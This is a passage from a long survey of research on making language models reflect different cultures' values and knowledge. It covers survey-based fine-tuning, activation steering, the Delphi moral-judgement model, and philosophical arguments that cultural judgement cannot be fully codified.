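Mentioning the user's country changed the answers less than the other country prompts did. A Jordanian who asks for an opinion may not want the average Jordanian's opinion, and Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether mentioning the user's country should change the answers at all.

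### CultureLLM: fifty questions, one answer per culture

*CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) was an early project that tried to train a culture's answers into a model's weights. It took 50 questions from the World Values Survey, used GPT-4 to reword them while keeping the original answers, and then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 separately for nine cultures, at about $6 each. It defined the cultures by language, averaging the answers from Jordan and Iraq for Arabic and those from Mexico and Argentina for Spanish.

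Each culture gets one answer per question, based on an average, so minority views are lost before training starts. When asked whether men make better political leaders than women, the Arabic model learns to answer "strongly agree" and the English model "disagree". Arabic speakers who disagree change the average only slightly. Rewording the survey items also introduced errors. In one published rewording, an item about making one's parents proud became "bring vanity to my parents".

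The researchers tested the models on 59 collections of text in the nine languages, mostly by asking whether a passage was offensive, hateful, biased or spam. The culture-specific models beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1% on average, and one model trained for all nine cultures beat it by more than 4%. However, recognizing spam in Turkish has little to do with the culture's values. Li and colleagues observe that GPT-3.5 sometimes responded that it couldn't judge a sentence without context, whereas their models usually gave a clear verdict, so part of the gain may come from giving a verdict more often.

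*From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) found that training on the World Values Survey alone can make a model's portrayals of different cultures more alike and interfere with its factual knowledge. Adding Wikipedia articles and, especially, short stories about social norms made the portrayals more distinct.

### Higher scores, fewer differences

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, measured this loss of distinctness. They fine-tuned six models with 4 to 9 billion weights on the answers that 20 people from each of 14 countries gave to 31 survey questions. They then gave the models descriptions of 80 other people per country, including their age, sex, education and social class, and compared the models' answers with those people's real ones.

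Their alignment score is the average agreement between the model and the person, with partial credit for near misses on ordered scales. Their diversity score is the average disagreement between the model's answers for people from different countries. Both run from 0 to 100. Fine-tuning raised alignment in every model, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points, while diversity collapsed:

| | Diversity before training | After training | After training without US and Australian data |
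|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Real people | 37.9 | – | – |

People used an average of 3.6 different options per question. The models used 2.1 to 2.7 before training and 1.1 to 1.7 afterwards. After training on all 14 countries, five of the six models chose the most popular human answer more often than people did.

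The models sometimes settled on an answer that most people had not given. When asked how much they trusted people of another nationality, nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "do not trust very much" every time, although 53.8% of the real people trusted them somewhat. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models chose a cautious answer close to most people's. But always answering "trust somewhat" would have scored about five points higher on the researchers' own measure.

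The test itself causes part of the flattening. Comparing a model with one person at a time rewards the majority answer, as in the example of the 75 and the 25. The researchers also set the models to always give their most likely answer, so a model that had learned that 60% of a group say yes and 40% say no would answer yes for every member of that group. The test therefore can't show whether a model has lost the minority view or still holds it as a less likely answer. But the untrained models gave far more varied answers under the same setting, which shows that after training the most likely answer hardly depends on whom the model is portraying.

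The paper reports scores for the Nigerian group that the models matched worst, as an example of who loses. For Qwen2.5, alignment with this group fell from 51.5 to 37.6. The paper describes a decline across all model families, but its figures show this only for training without US and Australian data. With the full data, alignment improved for three of the six models. Leaving out two rich English-speaking countries therefore worsened alignment with these Nigerians, and the paper doesn't establish why.

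Zhang and colleagues also looked at which neurons, the small units whose outputs a network combines, were most active when a model answered the questions. In most cases, fewer than 10% of the most active neurons before training were still among the most active afterwards. They suspect that fine-tuning concentrates cultural information in a narrow part of the network, but they don't claim to have proved the cause. They also didn't test other training methods or a way to prevent the flattening.

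### Helping Americans at the expense of older Chinese people

If training on everyone reduces the differences between groups, a developer might train a model only on the groups it portrays least accurately. Czolgowski and Iyasele tried this in September 2026 with 63 groups defined by country (China, Slovakia or the United States), sex, age and education. For each group, they asked each model 100 times how important God is in that person's life, then calculated the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the survey answers.

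The models were Google's Gemma3-12B, the Polish Bielik-11B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. None did best on its home country, with Slovakia standing in for Poland. Qwen did worst of all on Chinese people, at 0.436. Most of its answers were 7 or 8 on a ten-point scale, while 52% of the Chinese respondents answered 1.

The five groups that Bielik portrayed worst were all American. Among American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, for example, 37% chose 10, but 90% of Bielik's answers were 5. The researchers trained Bielik on each group's most common answers to non-religious questions, which took less than 14 minutes. This reduced the distance for those five groups by an average of 16.8% but increased it by 50.2% for the Chinese groups. Afterwards, the five worst-portrayed groups were all Chinese people over 50. The average change across all the untargeted groups was not statistically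 significant, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the increase for the Chinese groups.

Bielik improved on a religious question after training on other topics, which Czolgowski and Iyasele take as a sign that it had learned something general about Americans. A simpler explanation is that its answers moved up the scale for everybody. That would also fit the improvement for Slovaks, who are about as religious as the Americans in the survey. The same training failed on Qwen, whose answers got worse for four of the five targeted Chinese groups and better for the American ones.

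These results come from only one test question, so they can't show how often training shifts errors from one group to another. Developers could avoid some of the harm by keeping a separate set of adjustments for each country, as CultureLLM did, but the system would then need a way to determine whose answers a user wants. The training data would still contain only each group's most common answer, so the model would have no examples of dissent to learn from.

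### LKValues: what most Sri Lankans endorse

Global surveys may not cover what matters most in a particular country, so Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) began *LKValues* with their own survey for Sri Lanka, in Sinhala, Tamil and English. They took 51 candidate values from international questionnaires and language models' suggestions, and kept the 40 that more than half of the respondents endorsed. The 205 respondents were online volunteers, and few came from some ethnic and religious groups.

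The researchers then used GPT-5 Mini to turn Sri Lankan news reports into about 150,000 short scenarios, each with an explanation of how it supports one of the 40 values. They made the Sinhala versions with Google Translate, and fine-tuned three models on 50,000 general Sinhala examples and most of these scenarios. In each of their test's 1,000 items, a model decides whether one, both or neither of two statements is justifiable.

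| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | In Sinhala, before | In Sinhala, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, all weights trained | 0.610 | 0.863 | 0.491 | 0.801 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, small add-on trained | 0.645 | 0.736 | 0.563 | 0.735 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B, small add-on trained | 0.734 | 0.569 | 0.655 | 0.408 |

Some of the large gain in the first row may come from better formatting rather than cultural understanding, because 18.2% of that model's answers were in an invalid format before training and none were afterwards. If the scoring counted invalid answers as wrong, the model was already right in about 75% of its valid ones. The general Sinhala examples may also have helped. Gemma 4 31B, a larger model without any of this training, scored 0.953, and mentioning Sri Lanka in the prompt made little difference. The test may therefore measure general moral judgement and command of Sinhala more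 than knowledge of Sri Lankan values.

Muthugala and colleagues suggest that Aya needed different training settings. Aya wrote better English explanations than the other fine-tuned models, so it had learned the task it was trained on, but it did worse on the task used in the test.

The majority rule is a bigger problem for representing the country. It can exclude a value that nearly all members of a small community hold, while accepting one that only 51% of the country supports. Tamil speakers could answer the survey, but the training data and the test contain no Tamil. Because every explanation has to support its value, the model isn't trained on cases where two values conflict.

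### Whose answers, in which situations?

One can ask what a model should learn before asking how to train it. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected the Re³Culture dataset from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in Schwartz's and Hofstede's questionnaires, chose realistic situations, ranked the values that mattered in each, and wrote a response. They did this once from their own perspective and once based on what they thought their community expected.

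On Schwartz's questionnaire, the average difference between demographic groups within a culture was 0.306, nearly as large as the 0.354 between cultures. A sample of young city dwellers could therefore misrepresent a country almost as badly as a sample from a neighbouring country. When language models simulated the participants, their answers varied less than the real ones and were closer to those of people under 45. The simulated answers also tended to resemble what participants believed their community expected more than what participants valued themselves, so a model trained on them may learn more about a culture's perceived expectations than about its members' own values.

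The questionnaires also predicted conduct poorly. A person's questionnaire predicted which of two values relevant to a situation they would rank higher only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Priorities depended on the topic. Participants put conformity ahead of self-direction in questions of law and rights, but put self-direction far ahead in personal life choices. A language model sorted the values that participants named into Schwartz's ten, and its mistakes would have lowered the 53%, but the result is still a problem for any model fine-tuned on abstract survey answers.

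Developers often train models on people's choices between two replies. Yao and colleagues examined an older collection of such choices, all from conversations about values or controversial topics. Only 11.4% of the users' explanations mentioned agreement with their values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. People may not always recognize that their values influenced a choice, but a model trained on these choices would mostly learn to be helpful. People can also reach the same conclusion for different reasons. A Singaporean and a Chinese participant both wanted media companies held responsible for misinformation, one to protect accuracy and the other to protect public order.

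Ranked values are more informative, but still limited. When the researchers swapped the top two values in a ranking, a language model still judged 84.5% of responses consistent with the altered ranking, compared with 95.3% for the true rankings. The study also restricted participants to situations in which they thought their culture differed from others, so the data probably exaggerate the differences. The study defines a target for training but does not show how well a model could meet it.

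### Knowledge that the question doesn't bring out

Pumpkins in Japan are mostly green. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın et al., 2025) reports that GPT-4o called pumpkins orange when asked in Japanese, but green when asked about pumpkins in Japan. The knowledge was in the model's weights, but asking in Japanese wasn't enough to elicit it.

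They measured this gap with two-option questions about names, cities and customs, in which one option was American and the other fitted the language. The gap is the difference in how often a model chose the local option when asked in English with, for example, "I live in Turkey", and when asked in Turkish without it. It was 35 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B and 22 for Gemma 2 27B. Mentioning a single local dish, currency or city removed most of the gap. But naming the country also made the models' stories more alike and more stereotyped.

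To find where the change happens, the researchers ran Gemma 2 9B on two versions of a question and copied its internal state from one run into the other, one layer (a stage of calculation in the network) at a time. Copying worked best at about layers 23 to 30, whether the question indicated the culture by country or only by language.

They then changed the internal state directly, a technique known as activation steering. Let h(x) be the list of numbers that a layer produces for prompt *x*. The steering vector is the average over prompts that mention the country minus the average over the same prompts without it:

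v = mean of h(x with country) − mean of h(x without country)

While the model writes its reply, the researchers add a multiple of this vector:

h′ = h + α·v

The number *α* sets the strength, and a negative *α* pushes the answers towards the United States. The table gives the share of answers that fitted the local culture.

| | Local language only | With steering | With the country in the prompt |
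|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.43 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Names | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Questions written by a language model | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| CulturalBench, an existing test | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

Steering was less effective than naming the country, but the stories stayed more varied. A vector made only from questions about names also improved the answers about cities. More surprisingly, an average of the vectors for the other cultures raised the score for Russia from 0.55 to 0.69. The model may have a general direction for "answer for the place where people speak this language". The averaged vector could also simply point away from America, although Veselovsky and colleagues saw a similar improvement when all the options came from different cultures. They used a language model to judge stereotypes and hadn't yet asked people from those cultures.

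Other researchers look for the neurons that underlie cultural knowledge. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (Yamamoto, 2025) found that fewer than 1% of neurons account for much of a model's cultural knowledge. Switching them off lowered scores on cultural tests by up to 30% but barely affected general language tests. Some of these neurons are used for all cultures, and others for one culture and its relatives. Training on general language tasks could inadvertently damage cultural knowledge if it changed parts of the network with many of the shared neurons. A neuron that responds to Persian text may have nothing to do with Iranian customs, so *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate culture neurons from language neurons.

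Steering can target values as well as facts. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) makes steering vectors from pairs of opposite responses to the same dilemma, without naming any country. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) makes a vector for each of Schwartz's values and adds the vectors for the values a user holds. With either method, someone has to decide which values to steer toward, and a survey is the obvious source. One vector for a whole country may be too crude. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* tried this and suggests that a single fixed direction is a poor match for a target with six attributes, though a better search for the direction might help.

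### Can a representation be formal if nobody can read it?

A trained model's weights count as a formal representation because they are fixed numbers from which a machine can compute answers. A steering vector also counts, because researchers can store, scale, add and subtract it. In this narrow sense, a steering vector for Turkey is as formal as a row of survey averages.

A survey average has a known meaning because researchers asked a particular question and counted the answers, whereas the label on a vector only describes how researchers made it. "Turkey" means the difference between prompts with and without "I live in Turkey", and researchers must test that difference to learn what else it contains. Unlike Cyc, a steered model has no single rule to correct when someone objects to a reply, and weakening the vector also changes other replies.

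In *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025) argue that training on ever more cultural data makes the definition of cultural alignment depend on the models, in a form that people can't fully interpret. They want developers to state beforehand which cultural context a system is for. They also argue that alignment is a property of particular interactions, not of a model in general, which would mean that no vector could be "aligned with Iran" by itself.

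Ta'arof would be a good test. Researchers could make a vector from appropriate and inappropriate replies in TaarofBench, and it would probably make a model decline more offers of tea. If the model, playing a chief executive, also declined tea that an employee brought to a meeting, the vector would encode a tendency to refuse rather than an understanding of rank. Researchers could discover this only by testing such scenarios, and they wouldn't know how the model would behave in situations they hadn't tested.

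## Thick description and the claim that cultural judgement cannot be codified

Most of the methods so far turn cultural knowledge into rules or numbers, and each loses some of the context that people rely on. Some anthropologists and philosophers think this loss is unavoidable. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz held that an act has no meaning apart from its setting. The uncodifiability thesis in philosophy is that no finite set of rules captures what a competent person judges right in each situation. If these views are correct, longer lists of rules and larger surveys will never be enough to capture cultural judgement.

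### Necklaces that nobody wore

People from the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea, used to cross dangerous waters in small boats to exchange necklaces and armbands. As Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) retell it in *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, nobody wore them. A database could record one such exchange as

gives(a, b, necklace) ∧ gives(b, a, armband)

Both statements are true, but a reader would probably conclude that the traders risked drowning for very little. The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski, who studied this exchange (the Kula ring) in the 1910s, showed that the objects symbolised achievement and social standing. Kommers and colleagues compare pricing the objects as goods to valuing a Super Bowl trophy by how much soup it holds.

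Geertz used the term "thick description" for an account that includes an act's context and interpretation, whereas a thin description reports only the behaviour. He took the idea from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. *Culture in the Code* (2026) repeats Ryle's example of a quick contraction of the eyelid, which may be a twitch, a wink or a parody of a wink. The movement alone doesn't show which it is, just as the words alone don't show what a guest in Tehran means by "no, thank you".

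Thickness is a matter of degree. Kommers and colleagues point out that prose can be thin, and that several variables together can capture some context. An engineer could add to the Kula record that the necklaces bring prestige, and then add who recognizes this prestige and how a trader can lose it. Geertz's idea explains what a bare record leaves out, but a further argument is needed to show that such additions could never be completed.

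### Why a list of rules might never be complete

Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, makes such an argument about programs that take moral decisions on their own. It draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about following a rule and on a 1979 essay about virtue by the philosopher John McDowell. In outline:

1. A finite set of rules can mention only a limited number of kinds of circumstance, each of which can recur.
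2. What a person should do sometimes depends on circumstances that no such list contains, such as the history of one particular friendship.
3. Any finite set of rules, if someone applies it mechanically, will therefore sometimes give the wrong answer.
4. Further rules about how to apply the rules don't solve this, because people have to interpret those too.
5. People nevertheless judge alike, because they share natural reactions and an upbringing, which are part of what Wittgenstein called a form of life.
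6. AI systems do not share this form of life.
7. So people cannot rely on an AI system to judge well in the open-ended range of situations that they themselves face.

McDowell supplies the claim about wrong answers. However subtle the code, he wrote, there would always be situations where "a mechanical application of the rules" seemed wrong. Graff's example is a care robot whose patient refuses a medicine. Its rule might be

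refuses(x, m) ∧ lethal_risk_without(x, m) → alert_family(x)

Whether the robot should call the family depends partly on whether the patient can still decide rationally and how overbearing the relatives are. A programmer could add the condition that the family is "appropriately concerned", but would then need rules for recognizing appropriate concern, which people show through tone of voice, how often they visit and countless other things.

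Wittgenstein's contribution concerns learning. In his best-known example, a pupil learns to add 2 and correctly writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008. The pupil thinks this is going on in the same way. Up to that point, the pupil's answers fit both of these formulas for the *n*th number:

f(n) = 2n

g(n) = 2n if n ≤ 500, and 4n − 1000 if n > 500

No finite set of examples rules out every formula like *g*. The teacher can explain the rule in other words, but the pupil may misunderstand those too. Similarly, a child who has seen guests refuse tea twenty times could conclude that guests refuse the first offer, that they refuse hot drinks, or that they refuse anything from an older host. Most children draw the conclusion their parents intended. Wittgenstein thought they do so because of shared customs and reactions, which do not rest on a final rule.

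Graff calls the resulting skill moral sensitivity, the ability to notice which features of a situation matter and how they matter. Koutlaki's recordings suggest that ta'arof requires a similar skill, since a guest has to notice when a host has insisted more times than politeness alone would explain.

### What the argument rules out

The point about unique circumstances is weaker than it looks, because a formal language can describe something unique, such as a particular friendship. Formal languages can name individuals, and CARESSES stored facts about one resident that applied to nobody else. A limited vocabulary can also describe an unlimited number of situations, just as a few thousand words can form endlessly many sentences. It is difficult to know beforehand which facts about a friendship will matter, but this limits the people who write the rules more than it limits formal languages.

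The argument can't rule out every formal representation. A trained network consists of fixed weights and a procedure for combining them, so strictly speaking it is also a finite set of rules, although the rules aren't written in terms of guests or tea. An argument against all finite procedures would have to show that human judgement isn't a finite procedure, and the examples of friendship and number series don't show that. The thesis is plausible for lists of rules written in terms that people recognize, such as "the host outranks the guest". This narrower thesis fits the history of Cyc, where rules kept needing more conditions.

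Incomplete rules can still be useful, since people make mistakes too. Graff replies that people can learn from a mistake in ways that improve their judgement in other cases, whereas programmers correct a rule-based system by adding a rule for the case it got wrong. This is a fair objection to using such a system for every decision. But Graff accepts that rules may work where people can list nearly all the relevant features and want impersonal decisions, as when doctors share out scarce resources after a disaster. Mukurtu's access rules are a cultural example, because a community has already decided who may open each item.

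As a warning, Graff cites the Dutch tax office, which between 2004 and 2019 falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Most had made innocent administrative errors. Several politicians and journalists partly blamed checklists and algorithms that left officials too little freedom to judge individual cases.

A neural network doesn't need a list of features because it can find its own in the examples. Graff objects that, like Wittgenstein's pupil, it may continue from those examples in a way its teachers didn't intend. A care robot that learns to stop a patient who can't eat gluten from buying bread might also block gluten-free bread because it has the same shape. Some image classifiers have switched from "panda" to "gibbon" after changes to a picture that made no difference to human viewers. More training data reduces such errors, but Graff doubts that anyone could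 collect examples covering every future moral situation.

Graff grants that a network might in principle act as well as a good person. The problem is trust, because its trainers couldn't know this in advance. With people, we also look for signs of understanding, such as the reasons they give and how they respond to correction. Graff wrote that nobody can ask a network to imagine a situation from someone else's point of view. People now routinely ask language models to do this, and the models give reasons and revise their answers. But those reasons are weaker evidence of understanding than a person's. In the TaarofBench scenario about paying for dinner, for example, GPT-4o gave the right reply for a wrong reason.

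TaarofBench also allows a rough check of the claim about upbringing. Where ta'arof was expected, heritage speakers did better than people with no Iranian background but worse than native speakers, so upbringing seems to matter. But a small language model, which had no upbringing, nearly matched the native speakers after training on a few hundred scenarios, so examples were enough for the kinds of situation in the test. The test doesn't measure how the model would respond in other kinds of situation, which is what Wittgenstein's example is about.

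### Delphi: a network trained on moral judgements

In 2021, researchers in Seattle released Delphi, a neural network that takes a short description of a situation and returns a judgement such as "it's rude". They trained a language model with 11 billion weights on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, most of them by educated white Americans who did the work online. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, give examples of its successes and failures:

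| Situation | Delphi's judgement |
|---|---|
| Killing a bear | wrong |
| Killing a bear to save a child | okay |
| Killing a bear to please a child | wrong |
| Practising drums at 12:15 pm | okay |
| Practising drums at 12:30 pm | rude |
| Performing genocide if it creates jobs | okay |
| Greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek in France | normal |
| Greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek in Vietnam | rude |
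| Eating with your left hand in India | normal |

The researchers did not write a rule about bears and children, so the first three judgements show the flexibility that lists of rules lack. On 259 new situations with varying amounts of context, Delphi was right 88.7% of the time, while GPT-3's best result was 75.4%. But the judgements about drums and genocide are much like the pupil's 1004. The last judgement is a cultural error, because many people in India consider eating with the left hand unclean.

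Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, report that Delphi agreed with online workers on 92.8% of new examples from the same collection, averaged across two kinds of question. A majority of three workers decided whether each answer was plausible. When Delphi had to sort situations into good, bad and up to the individual, it matched the original label only 80.4% of the time. Both figures measure agreement with these American workers, so a high score is little evidence that Delphi's judgements would suit anyone else.

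Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that no improvement in accuracy would make such a system safe. They describe Delphi as learning p(j | s), the probability of a judgement *j* given a description *s*, so at best it imitates the people who supplied its data, as they judged at the time. They also doubt that anyone could say what a representative sample of all moral situations would look like. A line of text leaves out much of the context, and they cite an experiment in which people chose differently in virtual reality than when reading about the same dilemma.

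They also found that Delphi mixes different kinds of judgement. It answered "you shouldn't" both to drinking coffee if you're Mormon and to drinking coffee if you're pregnant. The first is a religious prohibition, which would no longer bind someone who left the church, and the second is health advice. A thick description would include this difference, which is missing from Delphi's answer.

Talat and colleagues object mainly to averaging people's moral judgements. When many people guess the weight of an ox, the average is often close to the truth, because the ox has a weight that someone can check. Morality has no such independent measurement, and the majority may be prejudiced, as in the parts of Europe where most people hold anti-Roma views. Talat and colleagues think people work out ethics through debate and dissent. They argue that a model that issues verdicts helps set norms, but nobody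 can argue with it or hold it responsible.

A later version of *Can Machines Learn Morality?* replies that Delphi only describes moral opinion, much as the World Values Survey reports what people believe without endorsing it. Jiang and colleagues also reject the objection that conflicting judgements make a poor starting point. Moral philosophers routinely begin with conflicting intuitions and adjust principles and judgements until they fit together, a method John Rawls called reflective equilibrium.

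They are right that a consistent theory can start from inconsistent opinions. But Delphi doesn't carry out the adjustment, as they acknowledge, so they are defending a project that others would still have to finish. Their comparison with the survey is less convincing. A survey reports what share of people in a country gave each answer, whereas "it's rude" doesn't identify who thinks so and reads as a verdict even with a disclaimer. An answer such as "most of the Americans we asked would call this rude" would have matched the developers' stated aim much better.

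The developers later combined Delphi with written rules. Their hybrid system checks judgements of a situation and its parts against ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill", and looks for the most consistent set. It judges their example of mass genocide for the greater good negatively, and a user can see which principle contributed to that judgement. The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate on morally extreme trick questions and 2.0% less accurate on ordinary ones. Graff expects hybrids to have the weakness of either rules or networks. If the rules always override the network, the system will misjudge exceptions, and if the network can override the rules, the system is only as reliable as the network's training.

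### Making meaning legible

Kommers and colleagues accept much of the case against rules and numbers but think language models can avoid the problems. They start from the political scientist James C. Scott's idea of legibility. A state can't ask every citizen what they want and use all the different answers, so it collects standard measurements, which make some facts visible to officials and hide others. Similarly, a music service records which songs people skip, but not whether they were playing music for a party or to get through a day's work.

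On this account, large institutions rely on thin descriptions because thick ones used to require human experts to write and read them. Hospitals could not employ an anthropologist for every patient, so they recorded readmissions and lengths of stay instead. Language models can write and read long descriptions cheaply. Kommers and colleagues therefore propose that the models work with human experts as "cultural critics at scale", so that an institution could consider what an event means to the people involved. The researchers do not claim that the models understand this meaning.

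They identify five challenges, one of which is preserving context. A swastika means different things in Western Europe and in a Buddhist country, but they don't think adding a field for the country solves the problem, because nobody can specify in advance all the context that a symbol needs. This applies the uncodifiability thesis to descriptions instead of rules. A language model that writes a description also has to choose what to include, although it can choose differently for each case.

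A system should also keep several interpretations where people disagree. Kommers and colleagues cite research in which language models distinguished the ordinary meaning of a phrase from a coded political one aimed at a particular audience. A model that can recognize both meanings may still report only one when someone asks for a summary. Fine-tuning for cultural alignment often pushed models towards one answer.

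Another challenge is to combine lived experience with critical distance. A gambler may talk about a slot machine and hitting it big, while an AI researcher describes an *n*-armed bandit with sparse rewards. Geertz thought an interpreter needs both kinds of description. For Zuni pottery, that would mean including both Enote's memories of his grandmother tasting the clay and a curator's comparison with other pots. The published text used to train a model probably includes far more writing by curators than by potters.

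Kommers and colleagues also distinguish what something means from how much it means. Psychologists often ask people to rate how meaningful an experience was, but a wedding and a funeral could both get 9 out of 10. People also rate the same event differently depending on the story it appears in.

Finally, meanings change, and describing them can contribute to the change. Young Zuni already learn who they are partly from museum catalogues that contain mistakes. If people read a language model's accounts of their own customs, those accounts could influence the customs, and later models would then learn from the result.

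Their most concrete proposal is to automate qualitative coding, the usual way social scientists turn prose into numbers. For example, a researcher defines signs of distress, and research assistants score social media posts for them from 0 (absent) to 3 (strongly present). Under the proposal, a language model would write the definition for each new case and apply it, and human coders would check a sample.

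The result is still a score from 0 to 3, which is odd given the paper's title. Each definition can suit its own case, but this makes scores harder to compare, because a 2 under a definition written for Tehran may not mean the same as a 2 under one written for Boston. Kommers and colleagues recognize a related danger, that their method could impose one standard on everyone in a way that is harder to notice than with an ordinary metric. They also warn that a state could use this way of interpreting personal data for surveillance.

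### Can anyone check the descriptions?

*Meaning Is Not A Metric* proposes this method but doesn't test it. Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation*, tested one step, the conversion of ethnographers' prose into codes. Seven models read 567 excerpts about rituals in 73 cultures and recorded whether each ritual had features such as dancing. The researchers compared the answers with an expert's using the F1 score:

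F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

*P* is the share of the model's reported features that the expert also recorded, and *R* is the share of the expert's features that the model found. A perfect score is 1. DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-OSS 120B had the best average, 0.41. The best models scored above 0.60 on the purpose of a ritual and on movements such as dancing, which the texts usually state. Scores were below 0.30 on features that require interpretation, such as psychological discomfort. Longer excerpts also lowered the scores, which is a problem for a method that depends on long descriptions.

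A single expert coded almost all of these features, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements. For six other features, two people coded every text. Their agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.92 for singing in unison to 0.25 for moving in unison, and the models generally did worse on features where the people agreed less. But the models also agreed with one another much less than the two people did (0.23 compared with 0.57 on average), so two institutions that used different models could get different codes from the same account. All seven models are well behind the best models of late 2026, which may do better.

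Checking model-written descriptions is harder because there is no single correct answer. *Polytropos* (2026) has five models describe museum objects. An image generator then draws each object from the description alone, and another program predicts the object's culture from the drawing. Museums' own descriptions are tested the same way for comparison. This measures how much visual information a description preserves, but a stereotyped description might score well because it makes the culture easier to identify. The test would also miss the errors that upset Enote, since a drawing of a Zuni pot looks the same whether the text calls it a seed jar or a water jar.

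*From annotation to reasoning* (2026) suggests judging an interpretation by whether the system supports it with evidence, keeps plausible alternatives open and responds well to informed criticism. These standards suit prose better than a single score does, but they can reward a well-argued account that insiders would reject. Orlowski and colleagues hold that users, not models, give an output its cultural meaning, and they want evaluation to include ethnographic methods.

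None of this work shows whether people would find a machine-written account of their own culture accurate. Researchers could ask several of the people described to mark each claim as true, false or disputed, and report where they disagree. To test whether an account is useful, researchers could have one group of non-Iranians read a model's description of ta'arof before answering the TaarofBench scenarios, a second group read an Iranian scholar's description, and a third read nothing. If the first group did no better than the third, the model's description would have failed the test, even if it was well written.

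### When a system has to choose

A description can leave open whether an offer of tea is ritual or sincere, but a guest has to answer. Let *p* be the probability that the offer is ritual, *A* the cost of accepting a ritual offer and *R* the cost of refusing a sincere one. Refusing is the better choice if

p · A > (1 − p) · R

Suppose *p* is 0.3, *A* is 5, and *R* is only 1 because a sincere host will offer again. The left-hand side is 1.5 and the right-hand side is 0.7, so the guest should refuse even though the offer is probably sincere. If the host is about to leave and won't ask again, *R* might rise to 4, which raises the right-hand side to 2.8, and the guest should accept.

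The numbers are invented, and Geertz would probably object to them. A thick description would help someone estimate them, for example by explaining that hosts are expected to insist. But the guest still has to reply according to one interpretation, and the other may be correct. People face this problem as much as machines do. Ta'arof makes the choice easier, because a first refusal gives the host another chance to show what the offer means.

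Graff's care robot can record that a patient's daughter is both loving and overbearing, but it must still either call her or not, and it may not get another chance to decide. If it stores the description with its decision, the patient can at least dispute the reasons, which was not possible with Delphi's one-line verdicts. This helps only if the description influenced the decision, since a language model can also write a convincing justification afterwards. When the patient's wishes are unclear and there is time, the robot could ask a nurse who knows the family.
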